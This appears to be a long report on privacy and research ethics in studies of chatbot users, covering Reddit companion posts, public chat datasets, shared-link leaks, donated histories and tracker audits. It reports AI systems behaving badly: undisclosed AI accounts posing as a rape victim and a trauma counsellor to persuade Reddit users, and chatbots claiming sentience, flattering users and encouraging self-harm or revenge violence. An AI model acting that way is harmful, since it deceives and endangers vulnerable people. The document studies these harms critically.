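Berkane and colleagues withheld the text and their labels, explaining that linking identifiable posts to emotional disclosures would make it easier to profile individual adolescents. That reasoning is sound, but they also released their codebook and code. Labelling the whole collection cost them $9.46, so anyone with the list of posts could produce similar labels for about the same price. Even without labels, the list reveals that a model judged each post to be about young people and AI companions.

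It would be safer to give the identifiers only to researchers who agree to keep them private, remove any posts that users delete, and leave the users alone. Kieserman and colleagues plan to share their Character.AI descriptions on request in a similar way. Controlled access would slow replication, and someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, but the delay seems worth it for posts by distressed teenagers.

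### Labels for addiction and distress

Agarwal and colleagues had a language model check each interaction that a user described for six signs of behavioural addiction, including anxiety after quitting and failed attempts to stop. Like OpenAI's emotional labels, the results can reveal things about people's mental health that they never stated. The team inferred sensitive attributes in the ordinary sense of the words, although it states that it did not "collect, infer, or process personal identifiers or sensitive user attributes".

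The researchers stress that the labels reflect people's own accounts, not clinical diagnoses, and they label interactions rather than people. These are reasonable cautions about how to read the results, but they do little to protect the people who wrote the posts. Each interaction comes from one post by one person, and a hostile former partner could use it to harm that person even without a diagnosis.

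Wrong labels can also hurt people. The model's addiction labels were 80% accurate on a random sample of 40 interactions judged by human annotators. In one example, someone made a light-hearted remark about blushing at work after sending a companion a picture of some food, and the model labelled it with one harm (distraction at work) and two signs of addiction. As with OpenAI's labels, such errors matter more in judgements about one person than in totals.

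Other studies record equally sensitive facts. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) studied 5,126 posts in which users of 47 mental-health subreddits discussed using AI for emotional support. The researchers recorded the condition each user mentioned and plan to release the dataset. The users had named these conditions themselves, but a file sorted by condition makes those users far easier to find than scattered posts do.

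Namvarpour and colleagues used a model to estimate whether each Reddit poster was between 13 and 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about one in twenty of the posts it labelled as written by teenagers were not, and it missed about a quarter of the posts that were. The team then extracted 17,053 word-for-word quotations, prioritizing passages on subjects such as dependence and distress. The exact wording allowed software to confirm that the model had not invented any quotations. That is a good reason to keep exact quotations during the analysis, but it is not a good reason to publish them.

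### What the posts revealed

Some of this research bears directly on people's safety. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion service, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. The study measured how much distress people expressed in the service's subreddits each day before and after a change, and used other subreddits to estimate how much they would have expressed without it.

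Expressions of suicidal thoughts, anxiety, stress and grief rose immediately after the disruptions. The rise in suicidal expression was larger when a company removed features that people relied on for the relationship. Reactions were also worse on several measures when users had poor support during the transition, such as no way to export old chats. Companies can act on both findings before they withdraw a model.

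The estimates probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access altogether or there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. A shutdown may also bring distressed people who rarely posted before to a subreddit, so the average post can become darker even if nobody's mood has changed. A post about suicide does not necessarily mean the writer is in immediate danger.

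Even so, the companies had not published this evidence. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate gave a single weekly rate of suicidal conversations and did not show whether the rate had changed when users lost GPT-4o. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, summarises a later MIT Media Lab study of five companion communities. The researchers found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it.

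Berkane and colleagues found that emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27% of teenagers' posts but 5% of parents' posts, while parents raised sexual content as a risk more often than teenagers did (47% against 6%). The researchers suggest that parents who read a chat log notice explicit messages, but not a conversation about a quarrel with a friend. Parents who rely on checking logs could therefore miss a growing emotional dependence.

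Agarwal and colleagues found signs of disruption to daily life in 25% of the interactions in which the chatbot acted as a coach, a higher share than when it acted as a romantic partner. Fabes found that only 45% of 5,504 posts were about the poster's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured such posts. Much of the rest was about technical problems.

These findings are all counts or trends. The researchers had to process individual posts to obtain them, but could have reported every number without quoting a member or releasing a labelled post. The benefits of the research are therefore a much stronger justification for collecting and analysing the posts than for exposing the people who wrote them.

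### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

The studies described so far observed what people had already written. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used several accounts and did not disclose that AI had written the replies. Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, an interview with one of the moderators, recounts that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers did not tell the moderators or Reddit until March 2025, when they were preparing to publish.

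The Zurich team also personalised some replies. According to the moderators' public statement at the time, another model guessed the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from past posts, and the AI used these guesses to tailor its argument. Namvarpour and colleagues also inferred age from posts, but they did so to select texts for study rather than to influence the people who wrote them.

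Members who had agreed to argue with strangers had not agreed to argue with software using an invented life story, and they could not refuse to take part because they did not know there was an experiment. A rape survivor might have given special weight to a reply supposedly from another survivor. The deception also harms people who never received one of the replies, because members now have reason to doubt whether anyone who describes a painful experience is real.

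A covert experiment has a scientific advantage, since people who know about a study may behave differently. Propagandists could run the same kind of campaign covertly, so it is useful to know how well it works. Still, the researchers could have asked the moderators to help recruit members who agreed in advance that some replies over the coming months might come from AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, making the results less realistic, but nobody would have received false testimony without agreeing to that possibility.

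### What moderators could add to individual consent

Publishing research about a small community affects all its members, including those who never posted. If one member lets a researcher quote them and name the subreddit, the other members may be mocked as a result. One person cannot consent on behalf of the rest, so there is a case for consulting the community as well.

Moderators are the obvious people for researchers to consult because they know whether a wave of harassment is under way, which threads are especially sensitive and which details would identify someone. They can also announce a study and let members opt out. Approaching members one by one without asking the moderators first would be the kind of unapproved outreach that the moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI objected to.

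They can also prevent mistakes. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so finding few posts on the subject there doesn't show that members lack interest in it. Fabes counted posts about AI consciousness in eight groups of subreddits, one of which included r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, but does not mention the ban. The Justice quotes the subreddit's statement that members voted for this rule. Members could presumably also vote on terms for researchers, such as requiring them to paraphrase quotations and respect deletions.

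But moderators cannot consent on behalf of thousands of people, and they may have their own reasons to discourage critical research. Some work for the companies concerned. Fabes excluded two subreddits because they were official company forums. If moderators like these could veto a study, the companies would regain control over research that outsiders can now do independently using public posts.

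A reasonable rule for observational research would be to consult moderators, publish any objections with the results and leave the decision to an ethics board. An experiment inside the community should also require the moderators' permission and the consent of everyone the researchers try to influence, because it would change what members read and whom they can trust.

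## Published chat collections and shared conversation links

Reddit posts show what people say about their chatbots, but usually not what the chatbots wrote back. Outside researchers have obtained full conversations in two main ways. Some ran a free chatbot service and published conversations from users who had consented. Others collected conversations that people had turned into web links with a "share" button, sometimes without realising that strangers could find them.

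### Free access in return for publication

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where anyone could talk to 25 language models without paying or registering. Visitors first had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to release their conversations. The researchers published a million conversations from April to August 2023, from about 210,000 IP addresses.

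The WildChat project offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, says users got this in exchange for "consensual chat history collection". Before their first message, users had to accept an agreement about how the team would collect, use and share their conversations. The agreement was more specific than general terms of use, which people often accept without reading. The first full release contained about a million conversations from April 2023 to spring 2024.

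Neither team could get consent from the people whom users mentioned, such as a wife or husband in a conversation about divorce.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, took its public data from an enlarged version of WildChat that runs to July 2025.

The enlarged version has an open licence. It gives each user's country and state and a hash of their IP address, a code that stays the same across conversations. Researchers can use the code to follow what may be one person over many months, which Anthropic did not let its outside partners do. The match is uncertain because people share and change IP addresses. The later data contain huge spikes in activity, much of it not real conversation, so the study used only chats from before September 2024.

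The hash also creates a risk, because if one conversation contains a name, a reader can attach that name to every other conversation with the same hash. *WildVis* (2024) describes a search tool for both collections that can show an individual user's patterns. In July and August 2024, people at 962 addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times.

Outsiders have used both collections to study how AI systems fail. Zheng and colleagues built a test of 110 messages, most of them harmful ones that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. The tool's next version scored 0.36 out of 1, against 0.71 for GPT-4. This choice of messages made a low score likely, but the team documented a weakness without OpenAI's help. More recently, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures.

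### Personal details that software missed

The WildChat team used software to remove identifiers before publication. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined what sensitive information remained. GPT-4 labeled the task and any sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address, and a different program then searched for identifying details. It found them in 48% of translation conversations and 16% of code-editing conversations, where few people would expect them. Someone who wants a translation may paste in a whole letter, including the names of people who never saw WildChat's agreement.

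The program flagged something in over 70% of conversations, but that figure overstates the danger because it includes organisations, dates and quantities. The 48% and 16% figures match the paper's rates for people's names alone, and even a name may belong to a fictional character. But some finds were clearly serious, including a real passport number and access codes for online services.

Removing every identifier would still leave sensitive material. GPT-4 labelled 6.3% of the conversations as sexual, 4.1% as about health care and 3.3% as about personal relationships. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they found. The researchers changed the names in the examples they printed but seem to have kept much of the users' wording, which could make the original conversations as easy to trace as quoted Reddit posts.

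### The "discoverable" checkbox

ChatGPT users who pressed "share" got a link that anyone could open. In mid-2025 OpenAI added an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of the box, which appeared under the heading "Public link created".

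Willison, who writes a blog about software, argues that users needed to know too much to understand the wording. They had to understand that a link can be open to anyone yet almost impossible to guess, and that a search engine removes this protection by listing it. Many people also click through such boxes without reading them. Someone sending a chat to a friend might not have realized that the option could make it appear in Google searches. This explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence of how many users misunderstood.

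In late July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google searches turned up thousands of these chats. In one, a user described their sex life, their unhappiness in a foreign country and what they said was post-traumatic stress disorder. The chats did not show account names, but some contained details that could identify the user. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, first called the label "sufficiently clear". Within days he announced that OpenAI was removing the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Researchers can therefore hardly treat a ticked box as proof that someone meant to publish a chat.

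OpenAI also worked to remove the chats from search results. They soon disappeared from Google but remained for a time in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to PCMag's *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, objected that technology companies treat the public "as guinea pigs" and wait to see whether anyone complains.

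Other services have had similar problems. People published humiliating secrets through the "Post to feed" button in Meta's AI app, even though Willison considers the button clearly worded. In July 2026, Virginia Commonwealth University's notice *Risks of share link features in AI chatbots* (2026) warned staff and students that search engines were listing shared chats from major AI platforms. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 chatbots sent the web addresses of conversations to at least one other company, usually through advertising or analytics code. Those companies could read any conversation that was open to anyone with the link.

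### Collections built from shared links

OpenAI could remove chats from its site and ask search engines to drop them, but it could not recall copies that others had made. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for the addresses of shared conversations. They opened the pages with an automated browser and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The search did not depend on OpenAI's checkbox, and the ChatGPT material goes back to May 2023, so *ShareChat* may include people who shared a link but never agreed to appear in web searches.

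*sharetrawl* (2026) extends that collection every week, using web archives, code sites and social media. By September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine chatbots. The table compares these two collections with the others in this section, including one from a privacy study by Mollaeefar and colleagues.

| Collection | Did users agree to publication? | Conversations | Treatment of personal details | Who can obtain the text |
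|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Yes, in a specific agreement | 1 million in the first full release | Software removed identifiers | Anyone |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes, in the terms of use | 1 million | Team tried to remove conversations that contained them | Anyone |
| ShareChat | No, but they created public links | 142,808 | Software removed identifiers | Anyone, for non-commercial research |
| sharetrawl | No, but they created public links | 244,484 | Maintainers warn that personal information remains | People whom the maintainers approve |
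| Mollaeefar and colleagues' collection | No, but they created public links | 102,627 | Software replaced identifiers before analysis | Nobody outside the team |

The approval process for sharetrawl is a real safeguard, but the files are unusually revealing. They include each chat's web address and, for many chats, the public post or page where the maintainers found the link, which could lead to a username. A language model has labelled 783 of the conversations as involving self-harm. Anyone with access could find these in seconds, although they must promise not to identify the people in them.

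People can ask for a conversation to be removed by opening a discussion on the dataset's page and giving the link. The maintainers then delete the conversation from the current files and earlier versions. But people must first know that their chat is in the collection, and the request may draw attention to a link they want to hide.

### Personal details in 100,000 shared chats

*Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 paper by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in the privacy journal PoPETs, studied the private information exposed through shared links. The team collected conversations from ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in August 2025 and analysed 100,342 of them. Software replaced recognisable identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with codes. A language model running on the team's own computer then searched users' messages for other private details and rated the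 risk of each disclosure.

The model found private details in 8,131 conversations, or about 8%. It rated roughly three-quarters of the 9,623 disclosures as low risk and another 247 as critical, a category that includes passwords and identifiable health records. Location was the largest category, but the model probably overcounted it, because it reported location details about twice as often as three privacy experts did in the 200 conversations they checked.

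The error rates from that check cannot be used to correct the 8% figure. The model missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which the experts found private details and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged at least 14% of the whole collection, not 8%, so the sample was evidently unlike the collection as a whole.

The best-known finding is that 60% of private disclosures in longer conversations (709 of 1,182, across 407 conversations) came in the last quarter of the conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as they grow comfortable with a chatbot, but acknowledge that users may simply give background first and specific details later.

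The method may add to the pattern. The team located each disclosure by dividing the position of the user's message by the total number of messages. If the count starts at one, a conversation that is just one long pasted document falls entirely in the last quarter, and a two-message chat has no messages in the first quarter. The finding is a good reason to warn users before they share a long conversation, but it isn't strong evidence that chatbots gradually make them less cautious.

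### What journalists learned from the links

Fast Company's reporters searched Google for part of the address that all shared ChatGPT links had in common, then read the results. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* soon drew on a much larger collection, which a researcher had scraped from the search results. The technology news site found what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and people trying to understand their relationships.

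The exposure was far larger than the first report had suggested, and it affected businesses as well as individuals. Neither report could show how common such chats were among ChatGPT users, because the reporters saw only conversations that people had shared. Still, Fast Company's report had a direct effect that most academic studies do not, as OpenAI removed the option within days.

The reporting also exposed people further. Instructions for checking whether readers' own chats were public could also help them find other people's. PCMag pointed readers to a conversation still available through other search engines. The journalists could have established the same facts by describing the kinds of material they found, without leading anyone to a particular chat.

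### Who appears in each collection

None of these collections is a fair sample of chatbot users. The Allen Institute for AI says that WildChat mainly attracted developers and others connected to information technology. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that some people may have used it to hide sexual or forbidden requests from OpenAI. Story-writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but not in a sample with only one conversation per IP address, so a few heavy users accounted for much of it. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly drew hobbyists and researchers, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes its conversations as evaluation sessions in which people tested models with hostile or explicit prompts.

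Shared links have almost the opposite bias, because people choose which conversations to show others. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in an earlier analysis of WildChat. Conversations in ShareChat were also longer. But people share outrageous chats as well as useful ones. In sharetrawl, a model flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations as harmful and 4.1% of ChatGPT ones. The difference may reflect what each chatbot's users like to post as much as how the chatbots behave.

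These biases matter most for rare harms. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm. That number cannot be used to test OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, because the users, definitions and unit of counting all differ. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used both ShareChat and WildChat, but cautions that differences between them could come from users' location or the model version as well as the method of collection. A finding that appears in both collections is more credible, though both could miss people who would never share a chat or use a research website.

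### Whether researchers should use shared chats

The argument for using shared chats is that anyone could open them. Yan and colleagues stress that they did not bypass a login or enter private accounts, and an ethics board approved their study. Outsiders can also use the links to study how commercial products behave, including the sources they cite, whereas WildChat covers only OpenAI's models on a plain research website. Companies rarely release such conversations themselves. Measuring how much private information the share buttons exposed also required examining some of what people had shared.

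Yan and colleagues add that these users did not adjust their behaviour for researchers, but that is because nobody asked them to take part in research. ShareChat defends using the conversations on the grounds that users shared them "voluntarily". Users did choose to create the links, but sending a link to a sister is not the same as giving it to every researcher who wants it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the conditions of sharing have both changed.

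Mollaeefar and colleagues take this problem more seriously. They write that the public backlash suggests users had not understood what they were doing. The researchers treated the conversations as confidential and read only the 200 they checked. They published only totals, withheld details of how they found the links and planned to delete the collection after publication. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the study on the same data. This is a substantial drawback, but a public copy would have prolonged the exposure that the study was meant to reduce.

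Their approach is justified for a study of accidental exposure. The case for a permanent, reusable collection is much weaker, because many of its uses do not require anyone's private disclosures. For example, Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT fully met 83% of users' requests and Perplexity 67%. Researchers could make that comparison with chats that people clearly meant for strangers, or with histories that users donate.

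A practical rule would be to keep only links that users themselves posted somewhere public, such as on X or an open forum, and to drop any that have since stopped working. Yan and colleagues considered monitoring those sites but judged it too difficult to do exhaustively. Sharetrawl already records where it found many of its links, so its maintainers could apply much of this rule now. The resulting collection would be smaller and even more weighted towards chats that people wanted to show off. Researchers would learn little from it about people in distress, who are the least likely to post their conversations publicly.

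## Donated chat histories and audits with test accounts

Most people whose shared links ended up in research collections had not agreed to take part in a study. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. In data donation, people obtain their own chat histories and give them to a study. In an audit with test accounts, researchers open accounts, type invented messages and record what the service does, so they don't need anybody's chats.

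### How people donate their histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, a total of 138,000 conversations. Each donation took five steps:

1. The researchers recruited a regular user through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.
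2. The donor asked OpenAI for a copy of their data, following the researchers' instructions. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them.
3. The researchers explained the risks, and the donor gave explicit consent.
4. The donor uploaded the conversations but not the file containing their name, email address and phone number.
5. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional extras, such as files the donor had shared with ChatGPT.

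The team keeps the data on secure servers and has promised to delete it within three years of the project's end. About half of the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR would not normally give them this right, so they probably depended on OpenAI choosing to offer a download. A company could stop offering downloads, but it has to answer a legal request.

The filter in step 4 removes a donor's contact details but leaves everything they typed. The study describes no way for donors to withhold individual conversations. If the man with the numb hand took part, he would have to either donate the chat about his marriage along with the others or delete it before requesting a copy of his chat history.

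The study could not have influenced most of the donated messages, because donors wrote them before they had heard of it. This is a clear advantage over WildChat, whose users knew from the start that researchers would publish their chats. Donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's most active users. Self-censorship on WildChat may explain part of that gap, but people may also have used its plain website for different things.

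The histories also cover years, so they show how use changes over time. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share of conversations in which a donor followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. GPT-4o also labeled the conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 72% of the time for relationships and 75% of the time for suggestions. Karnam and colleagues chose an OpenAI model partly because OpenAI already held the conversations, so they didn't have to share them with another company.

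### What ChatGPT saved about its users

ChatGPT can save short notes about a user and draw on them in later chats. The donated files recorded each time it did so. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined files from 80 of the donors, most in Europe and a third in the United States, and found 2,050 notes about 65 of them.

Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "save". The researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The true share of unrequested notes may be somewhat lower, because the trigger words they list are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

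OpenAI's help pages say that ChatGPT can save notes automatically but has been trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The notes fit that policy poorly. The team used GPT-4o to label them, and it marked 28% as containing personal data and 7%, or about 140 notes, as containing special-category data, such as health or religion. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive subjects, roughly 60 sensitive notes would remain that nobody had asked for. The count is rough because the researchers agreed with only 74% of the personal-data labels they checked.

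About half of the notes (52%) described something in the user's mind, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The GDPR doesn't treat such a note as special-category data, though many people would rather have a minor illness exposed.

Most notes were accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased what the user had written, and that 9% had weak support or none. When one donor asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of notes are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, is weaker evidence of accuracy because it appears to be the average share of a note's words that occur somewhere in the user's history.

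In this case, donated chat histories let outsiders check a company's stated policy against its records. Researchers with a test account could have shown that ChatGPT saves notes without being asked, but not how often it does so with real people or what it keeps.

### Guessing who the donors are

Researchers who hold donated chats usually remove names and other identifiers. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model could still infer about the donors. They recruited ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan in February 2026 through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks. The donors uploaded their full chat histories and reported their age, gender and country.

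The collection held 1.24 million messages, and a model classified 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Work and education accounted for a quarter of these, followed by lifestyle and mood. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. The 34.5% is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves. Someone who asked about diabetes for a school essay could have been counted as disclosing an illness.

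For the main test, Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3, a Meta model that anyone can download, to remove every message in which users identified themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also dropped people with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 people. They then used the same model to guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the guesses are right with the share of each group the model correctly identifies.

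| | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The age result is weak because the language model barely beat the simpler one. For gender, Llama was correct for 76% of people, while answering "male" every time would have been correct for 66%. Llama did best on country, and when it guessed correctly, the first 5% of a history was usually enough.

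The country result needs some caution. Zaman and Garimella say in one part of the paper that they removed named places, but elsewhere they say they used the place-name software only to measure disclosure. If the names stayed in, a mention of Lagos could have revealed the user's country. Many Brazilians were also easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese, without any subtle clue in their style.

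The model's accuracy varied between groups. It correctly identified 89% of men but only 50% of women, and 95% of Indians but only 53% of Pakistanis. It put 69% of people under 25 in the right age bracket, but none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Of the 124 times it named a country outside the four, 113 were the United States or Britain. In its written explanations, it tended to cite technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. These explanations are consistent with its mistakes, though a model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

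So a young Indian man who asked about software was profiled correctly, while a Pakistani woman who asked the same questions might be listed in an advertiser's files as an American man. The wrong label protects her privacy in a sense, but a company that relies on it may show her the wrong jobs or prices.

Zaman and Garimella conclude that anonymisation of such logs is an "illusion", but their experiment shows only that a model can guess donors' traits. It did not re-identify anyone, since knowing that somebody is a Brazilian man aged 25 to 34 leaves millions of candidates. The guesses would matter more to someone who already had a short list, such as a colleague who knew which employees had donated. They also matter when a guess is harmful in itself. For 212 Indian donors who added their Google and YouTube histories, the model inferred how they had voted in 2024 better from ChatGPT (0.52)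 than from any other record, though still poorly. It inferred religion best from YouTube searches (0.83, against 0.71 from ChatGPT).

### Chat logs from people who report harm

A random group of donors would contain few people whom a chatbot had seriously hurt, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues sought them out for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The Stanford-led team ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. It also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people who report emotional harm from AI. With the donors' consent, the non-profit had identifiers removed before the researchers saw those logs. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events described in their chats.

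The final sample was 19 people and 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The team kept only logs that showed signs of delusions, so the study cannot show how common such delusions are.

The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 labels, such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Google model applied the labels to every message. In a check of 560 messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority view 77.9% of the time, but they were little better than chance at identifying whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed the false alarms, but nobody read all the other messages for cases the model had missed.

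| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages that gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot messages that claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% |
| User messages that showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Suicidal messages after which the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% |
| Suicidal messages after which it encouraged or enabled self-harm | 9.9% |
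| Violent messages after which it discouraged violence | 16.7% |

The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. Both are alarming, but they rest on 82 messages from at most 19 people. In one case, a man who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

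Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk may keep people engaged, but an absorbing conversation also gives more opportunities for declarations of love. The study also has no comparison group. To learn whether the chatbot flattered these 19 people more than others, researchers could apply the same labels to chat histories from ordinary donors like those in *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

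Even so, the logs record how a chatbot answered people over the course of a breakdown, which no company has published. OpenAI's estimates count users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning but don't include what ChatGPT wrote back to them. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and computing credits but did not supply the chats, and the results do not reflect well on the company.

The team removed identifiers and will not release the full logs. But its paper quotes messages and summarises what went wrong for each participant, and some participants had already told their stories to the press, so a reader who remembers the coverage could probably match a summary to a name. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Family members provided some of the logs, and a relative presumably gave permission for this one, but the person who wrote the messages could not. The log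 was still worth studying because no surviving volunteer could have shown how the chatbot behaved in that conversation.

### What a donor's consent does not cover

People who donate their chat histories are not a representative group. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that their Clickworker volunteers were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their compatriots. Donors recruited through Prolific had to be regular users already. Small samples also miss rare crises. Moore and colleagues addressed this by seeking out people who reported harm, but they therefore could not estimate how common such harm is.

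Payment raises a different worry, because five dollars is a small sum to some donors but enough to persuade others to share years of private conversations. Zaman and Garimella paid more than the local minimum wage, which is fair for the time spent but doesn't establish what the disclosure itself is worth.

A donated chat history also includes information about other people. Karnam and colleagues found that information about family and friends was one of the most common kinds of personal data in users' messages, almost as common as location. If the man with the numb hand donated his chats, the study would include his account of his wife, which she could not see or correct. Asking everyone a donor mentions for permission would be unworkable, and would reveal to the wife that he had discussed the marriage. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by running their software on the donor's own computer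 and collecting only labels or counts. They would then be unable to check a strange result against the text, which Moore and colleagues did with the violent messages.

Later inferences are harder to consent to because donors cannot know what a future model will be able to detect. The 80 people in the memory study had consented to share their data "for research purposes". Dash and colleagues used it to train models that predict what ChatGPT might note about a person from any message. When these models generated a note for every message, 32% to 35% of the notes contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's real notes. The team aimed to protect users and also built a tool that rewrites questions to reveal less, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. But donors who thought they were helping to study chatbot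 habits might not have expected their data to train models that infer personal information.

Zaman and Garimella were more specific, telling donors that the research concerned what AI systems can infer about users. They also collected the Indian donors' caste but kept it out of the experiments, partly because they feared lending legitimacy to automated caste profiling. They have reserved that analysis for a separate study with more safeguards. Donors must rely on the researchers' restraint because they have already shared both their chats and their caste.

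Tools built from donated chats can be used beyond the study that collected them. Moore and colleagues propose that companies or regulators use their labels to flag worrying chats, and that crisis workers might then join the conversation. They warn that false positives remain a problem. If the proposal were adopted, people who donated their chats to explain what had happened to them would have helped build a system for monitoring other users, which would be function creep even if the motive were kind.

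A better consent form would list the planned inferences, set a deletion date and require the researchers to ask again before using the chats for a new purpose. It would still not protect the wife, and the strongest safeguard for her is for researchers not to collect the passage about her.

### Audits with test accounts

An audit avoids these difficulties because the user is fictional. Researchers open a new account with an invented name, type a fixed message and record everything the browser sends. They then search the traffic for the message, the conversation's title and web address, the account's email address, and common coded versions of each. If any of these goes to another company's server, the chatbot has shared it with a third party.

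For *Tracking Conversations*, researchers at the University of California, Davis typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. They found that 17 shared information with at least one third party, usually an advertising or analytics company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. The first two belong to Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses, so an advertising company may still hold the data.

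Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text of the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" tool that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can see how people use it. The privacy policies of all three services named some outside companies but omitted Clarity. In the private chat modes that some chatbots offered, the researchers saw no conversation text or user identity reach a third party.

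In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 services in May 2026, including 17 built for education, health or legal questions. They submitted two messages in separate chats and switched between the chats, as a real user might. Outside trackers received conversation titles from 21 services and the exact words of the user's message from nine.

The titles leak because tracking code collects page titles to infer what interests a visitor. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's running shoes". A chatbot writes a title for each conversation from what the user typed, so the man's might be "Numb hand and divorce", and the same code would pass that on. All nine of the general-purpose services that the team examined more closely leaked the title when the user returned to an old chat. Three leaked nothing until then, so a test that stopped after one message would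 have missed them.

Some trackers could also identify the user. Of 13 general-purpose services that leaked conversation content, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal-advice service, sent the conversation's title and the email address together to Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Some services first converted the address into a code, but a given address always produces the same code, so a company that already knows the address can still recognise the person.

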